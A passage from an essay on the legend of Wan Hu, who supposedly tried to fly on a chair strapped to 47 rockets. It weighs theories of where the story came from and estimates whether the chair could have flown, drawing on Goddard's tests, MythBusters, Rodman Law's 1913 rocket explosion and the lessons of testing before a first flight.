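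Still, the older version is worth following up. Wang taught Qian shortly before Qian left for America in 1935. If Wang told him the story then, somebody in China knew it about ten years before Zim's book came out, in a period from which no version survives. Even then, the story may not be a Chinese tradition, because Wang had studied aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1920s and could have heard it there. A lecture note or article from the 1930s in which Wang tells the story would be the first known version from that period.

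### Missionaries or a lost book

Li Chengzhi, a Chinese historian of aerospace, made the best general case for a Chinese origin in a 2023 essay in the journal *People's Tribune*. He thought it unlikely that writers in several Western countries would have invented a flying Chinese official without any source. He suggested that European missionaries, who began to arrive in the late Ming, may have heard the story in China and passed it on by word of mouth, or that Western writers may have drawn indirectly on a Chinese text that has since disappeared.

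The number of countries adds little, because the recurring 47 rockets suggest that these writers were copying one another.

Missionaries could reasonably have passed on the story, but they wrote a great deal and nobody has found it in their letters or books. The Jesuit Matteo Ricci, who settled in China in 1583, was astonished at how much gunpowder the people of Nanjing used in their New Year fireworks, so he would have enjoyed a story about a man on a rocket chair. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also reports no known published source before Watkins. If the story was passed on only by word of mouth, Europeans would have had to repeat it for perhaps two or three centuries without writing it down or losing the number 47.

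The 1909 version also does not fit this theory. If missionaries had brought home an account of a recent event from the Ming dynasty, the earliest Western text should be the closest to that event, but the 1909 version gives the man a different name and dates the story to 2000 BC. Only the beating suits the Ming, whose emperors did have officials flogged at court. But the mandarin with his bamboo rod was already a stock joke in the West, so Watkins would not have needed a missionary source for that detail.

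The idea that the story came from a lost Chinese text is harder to argue against, because much Ming writing has disappeared. Xinmin Weekly gives the example of the admiral Zheng He, who led huge fleets across the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth century and whose technical records soon went missing. But other Chinese writers described his voyages, and nobody doubts that they took place. If a lost text was the source for Wan Hu, at least one person who could tell a Westerner about him must have read it before every trace of him disappeared in China. Ling's list of Ming rocket launchers includes ones that fired 10, 20, 30, 32, 40 or 200 arrows at a time, but none that fired 47, the number of rockets in the legend.

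## Whether the chair could have flown, and the lessons drawn from it

In most of the Chinese versions, Wan Hu gets off the ground, and in Chiculture's he travels several hundred metres. No surviving document confirms this, but simple arithmetic shows how far such a chair might have gone.

### Enough thrust

If Wan Hu, his chair and his kites had a mass of 100 kg, they would weigh about 980 newtons (N). To hold them up without help from the kites, the 47 rockets would need a combined thrust of about 980 N, or about 21 N each. That is about the weight of two litres of water, which seems small for a big rocket.

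But each rocket uses up powder quickly as it pushes. A rocket's thrust equals the mass of gas it throws out each second times the gas's speed. If the gas leaves at 800 metres per second, a rocket must burn 21 ÷ 800 = 0.026 kg of powder every second to produce 21 N. All 47 would burn about 1.2 kg a second.

That speed is about right for good modern motors. Estes, an American company, has sold small black-powder motors to model-rocket hobbyists since the 1950s. Purdue University's reference page *Estes Black powder model rocket engines* gives figures for the company's C6 and D12 motors that work out to speeds of about 833 and 806 metres per second.

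Older rockets were much worse. In *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, Goddard (1919) tested ordinary rockets and a larger type that ships carried. He calculated the speed of the gas from how far the recoil moved a 70-kilogram pendulum. The gas came out at about 300 metres per second, and about 2% of the heat in the powder had turned into motion. He then fired smokeless powder, a nineteenth-century invention, in a strong steel chamber with a smooth tapered nozzle, and the gas came out about eight times as fast.

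| Rocket | Figures from | Exhaust speed (m/s) | Powder each of 47 rockets must burn per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary black-powder rocket | Goddard | 292 | 71 g |
| Ship rocket, black powder | Goddard | 314 | 66 g |
| Estes D12, black powder | Purdue | 806 | 26 g |
| Estes C6, black powder | Purdue | 833 | 25 g |
| Steel chamber, smokeless powder | Goddard | 2,434 | 9 g |

Ming rocket-makers had neither steel chambers nor tapered nozzles of this kind, so the first two rows are probably the best guide to the rockets Wan Hu could have bought, though even they may overstate how well his rockets performed.

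The ship rocket weighed 640 grams, of which only 130 grams was powder. Forty-seven of them would add 30 kg to the load, and their powder could hold the chair up for about a second and a half. If all the powder burned in an instant and nothing burst, it would throw the chair upwards at about 15 metres per second, enough to rise about 12 metres. The fall back could easily kill Wan Hu.

Bigger rockets would help less than their size suggests, because only a fifth of the ship rocket was powder and the rockets would have had to lift the rest as well. Goddard found that one of these rockets, lightened and carrying nothing, had a range of a quarter of a mile (about 400 metres) and peaked just below 150 metres. In Chiculture's version, then, Wan Hu flew about as far in his chair as a good rocket of Goddard's day could fly by itself.

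The kites are the most sensible part of the design. A kite that moves fast enough carries weight as a wing does, so the rockets only have to push it forwards. Two kites of five square metres each might carry the loaded chair at around 15 metres per second, roughly the speed that 47 ship rockets could give it. If the rockets were behind him, as in the Chinese version of Zim, and he had a smooth slope to run down, Wan Hu might have managed a hop of a few tens of metres. Watkins's version puts the rockets underneath him, and the kites would then mostly have got in the way.

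### Forty-seven fuses

These sums treat the 47 rockets as one big rocket. But 47 people with torches can't light 47 fuses at the same instant, and no two hand-made fuses burn at exactly the same rate.

If one rocket a metre from the middle of the chair fails to light while the one opposite burns normally, the uneven push starts to turn the chair over. How fast it turns depends on how the load is spread out, but with a moment of inertia of 30 kg m², which is a rough guess, the chair tilts by about 20 degrees after one second and about 80 degrees after two. By then it is almost on its side, and the rockets are driving it along the ground.

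Even if all 47 rockets lit together, some would burn out before others, and the chair would then tip over in the air. Wan Hu had no way of correcting this. A shaft helps keep a fire arrow pointing forwards, and a stick does the same for a firework, but both need air flowing past them quickly, and a heavy chair would start very slowly.

Any of the 47 rockets could also have burst. Nobody has test records for Ming rockets, so the figures here are invented for illustration. If each rocket had a 2% chance of bursting, the chance that all 47 stayed whole would be 0.98^47, or about 39%, and at least one would burst in about 61% of attempts. That 61% falls to 38% if each rocket's chance of bursting is 1%, and rises to 91% if it is 5%. For a 90% chance of no burst, Wan Hu would have needed rockets of which only about one in 450 burst.

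The calculation treats the rockets as independent, but they wouldn't be. If one workshop had packed all 47 from the same bad powder, several might burst together while another customer's rockets all worked. One burst could also set off its neighbours. Still, at 2% the average number of bursts per attempt is just under one. Wang Tu suffers a single burst in Watkins's 1909 joke, which may therefore be the most realistic version of the story.

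### A dummy and a stuntman

The American television programme *MythBusters* built the chair for an episode first broadcast on 5 December 2004. The episode took the story from Zim, made Wan Hu an astrologer, and tested whether he could have reached space on 47 bamboo rockets, using a crash-test dummy called Buster in his place. The rockets heated one another until they exploded on the launch pad, nearly destroying the chair and badly burning Buster.

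When the smoke cleared, the crew could not see the dummy or the chair, although both were lying next to the pad. This is the most interesting result of the test because it shows how an honest witness to such an explosion might have reported that the man had disappeared.

The team then tried 47 modern I-class hobby rocket motors. The chair shot to one side because the motors fired unevenly and the weight was badly balanced. The team concluded that rockets small enough to strap to a chair could not lift it properly.

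Lack of powder was probably not the second chair's main problem. Hobbyists grade motors by total impulse, which is thrust multiplied by burning time, and as Purdue explains, each letter of the alphabet stands for twice the impulse of the one before. An I motor delivers at least 320 newton-seconds, so 47 of them deliver at least 15,000, about eight times what 47 of Goddard's ship rockets could. In theory, that could hold up 100 kg for about 15 seconds, or somewhat less given the weight of the motors. The motors' thrust at any one moment may still have been too low, but if a chair flies off sideways, the problem is steering, and more powder would make it worse.

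*MythBusters* declared the myth "busted", and was right that the chair could not have reached space. But in most versions Wan Hu blows up, crashes or vanishes in the smoke, so a failed launch is hardly evidence against them. Nor does one failure by a television crew show that every such chair would explode on the ground, since a Ming arsenal with generations of practice may have packed better bamboo rockets. The physics rules out the long flights, but it is entirely possible that a man sat down among 47 rockets and died.

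Frederick Rodman Law, the stuntman who survived the explosion of his rocket in 1913, avoided the problem of many fuses by using a single tube. According to Centauri Dreams, it was 14 metres tall and held 408 kg of gunpowder, and he sat about five metres above the ground. He meant to fly from Jersey City towards Elizabeth, 19 kilometres away, jump out at about 1,000 metres and come down by parachute. The explosion knocked over most of the crowd of about 150.

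Newspapers as far away as New Zealand carried the story, with slightly different details. In the Poverty Bay Herald's *The Human Fly* (1913), the charge is 800 pounds (363 kg), and the rocket leaps forward a few feet before it bursts. Law lies unconscious for perhaps ten seconds, then gets up, looks around and says, "I thought I was going up." The Evening Star's *A Human Rocket* (1913) adds that a film company had paid him and that he planned to use a stronger cylinder next time.

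Even a stronger cylinder would not have carried Law very high. The Evening Star reported that the apparatus weighed about five tons with him inside. If that is right, 800 pounds of powder burning as well as it did in Goddard's rockets would have lifted it only about 25 metres. Even with the exhaust speed of a modern Estes motor, it would have reached no more than about 180 metres. A height of 25 metres is too low to open a parachute, so Law may have been lucky that the apparatus exploded.

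Law's escape makes Wang Tu's survival easier to believe. It is weaker evidence about Wan Hu, because Law wore padding and a helmet and sat above his powder, whereas Wan Hu had rockets all around him. Gizmodo, which treats Wan Hu as apocryphal, reports that an anonymous inventor really died the same way in 1871, but this is hard to check without a name.

### A martyr and a joke

In 1960, a year before the first human spaceflight, a US Air Force manual called Wan Hu "the first martyr in man's struggle to achieve space flight". Chinese newspapers also treat him as a man who gave his life for progress. Science and Technology Daily admits that his plan looks extremely dangerous but calls the design "remarkably innovative and reasonable". In its version, he holds one huge kite as a parachute for his return from the heavens. The newspaper adds that nobody knows for certain whether he succeeded,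 but the chair would have struggled to rise higher than a house.

The July 2021 article in Xinmin Weekly has a more cautious heading, which translates roughly as "Not every daredevil can achieve great things", but the passage under it is not cautious. It opens with an invented conversation in which a servant says he is frightened, and his master replies that he will open a road to the sky for later generations even if the attempt smashes him to pieces. The article then praises daredevils for their part in developing steam engines, ships and aeroplanes.

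The magazine's next example supports its heading better. The admiral Zheng He had far bigger fleets than Columbus, but China soon stopped sending them. The magazine quotes a Chinese historian of science who blames the lack of a lasting economic motive, because the voyages cost a fortune and brought little back. On that view, even a successful flight by Wan Hu could have changed nothing if nobody had a reason to pay for a second chair.

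American and British writers have more often told the story as a joke. In *This New Ocean* (1999), a history of the space age, William Burrows began with the caveat "If it really happened" and credited Wan Hu with a "triple distinction": the first rocket ride, the first powered flight in a heavier-than-air machine, and being "the first rocket pilot to get killed during a test flight". All three require the chair to have left the ground.

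BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Ancient astronauts and the very, very early Space Race* (2023) is less careful. It notes that Wan Hu's name varies but doesn't mention any doubt about whether he existed. It jokes about health and safety officers thumbing through their manuals before the launch, but ends by placing him with the Apollo crews among the "true pioneers". *Kung Fu Panda* uses the legend only for comedy. Its hero straps fireworks to a chair to get into a ceremony, an idea the directors traced to the legend.

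Rodman Law was a real man who survived his rocket accident, and he became a joke within months. In July 1913 an advertisement in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, *A Human Rocket* (1913), retold the accident and recommended that he buy a tin of Red Cross Ointment before his next attempt.

*47 Rockets, 2 Kites, and a Chair*, an essay on the University of Michigan's student arts blog, Arts at Michigan, imagines Wan Hu still travelling among the stars, then concedes that he must have been blown to pieces and blames science for spoiling the wonder. The essay depends on his having vanished without trace, but Watkins's account does not include that detail, and the dummy in the *MythBusters* test ended up lying beside the pad.

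New retellings keep appearing. In October 2026 the amateur astronomer Surendran Punnassery told the story in the children's section of Mathrubhumi, a Malayalam-language newspaper in India. The headline calls Wan Hu the world's first "space traveller", with the quotation marks in the original. The newspaper's English summary calls the story a legend, but it also introduces him as "the 16th-century Chinese official who attempted to reach the Moon", which seems to treat the attempt itself as fact.

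Ksenia Kovalenko, writing in the Ukrainian magazine Focus on 1 December 2026, is much more open about the doubts. She reports that most historians consider the story invented, and mentions the missing Chinese records and the 1909 version. But her headline, which is all many people will read, states as fact that a Ming official tried to fly to the Moon.

### The first trial

None of these writers asks what an invented death could prove. It can't show how dangerous it is to be a pioneer. Measuring that danger would mean counting the people who tried something new, including the forgotten survivors, and a man who may never have existed can't be counted. Even if Wan Hu did exist, he would be only one case, remembered because he died spectacularly.

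Wan Hu also makes a poor martyr for progress, because nobody in the story learns anything from his death. In the usual version, the witnesses can't say where he went. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, is a better example. *If a technology may introduce catastrophic risks, how do you develop it?*, an essay on the Progress Forum website, recounts that Lilienthal had made many successful experiments before he lost control one day, fell and broke his neck. News of his death moved the Wright brothers to take up flying. They decided that control was the key problem and started there, which they could do because people knew who Lilienthal was, what he had flown and how he had crashed.

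Even if the story is untrue, it illustrates a clear mistake, which is that Wan Hu rode in the chair on its first full-scale test. He could have tied one rocket to a weighing beam to measure its pull, and then lit 47 of them under a chair loaded with sacks of rice. He would have lost only a chair and some rockets, and would probably have learned everything that *MythBusters* found out with Buster. The idea of sending something else up first is older than the programme. According to Gizmodo, the French firework-maker Claude Ruggieri sent a ram up 600 feet (about 180 metres) by rocket in 1806, and it survived.

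Testing makes a first flight less dangerous, though not safe. Somebody still has to go first, and Lilienthal was killed despite his many safe glides. But a pilot who goes up after a hundred tests is risking his life only on whatever they missed, and Wan Hu had far more to risk, because he didn't even know whether 47 rockets in a bunch would explode.

Wan Hu behaves better than some real experimenters in that he takes the seat himself. The emperor Kao Yang used prisoners. Ruggieri planned to launch a person from Paris around 1830. According to Centauri Dreams, the police stopped him when the volunteer turned out to be a small boy, though this story too is hard to confirm.

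Wan Hu's attendants were also in danger. They had to run to the chair with lighted torches and ignite its 47 large rockets, on the orders of an official they could hardly refuse. Law's single rocket threw most of the onlookers to the ground, though they were presumably standing further away. In Xinmin Weekly's dialogue, the frightened servant worries only about his master's life. Neither Watkins nor Zim mentioned what happened to the men with the candles and torches.
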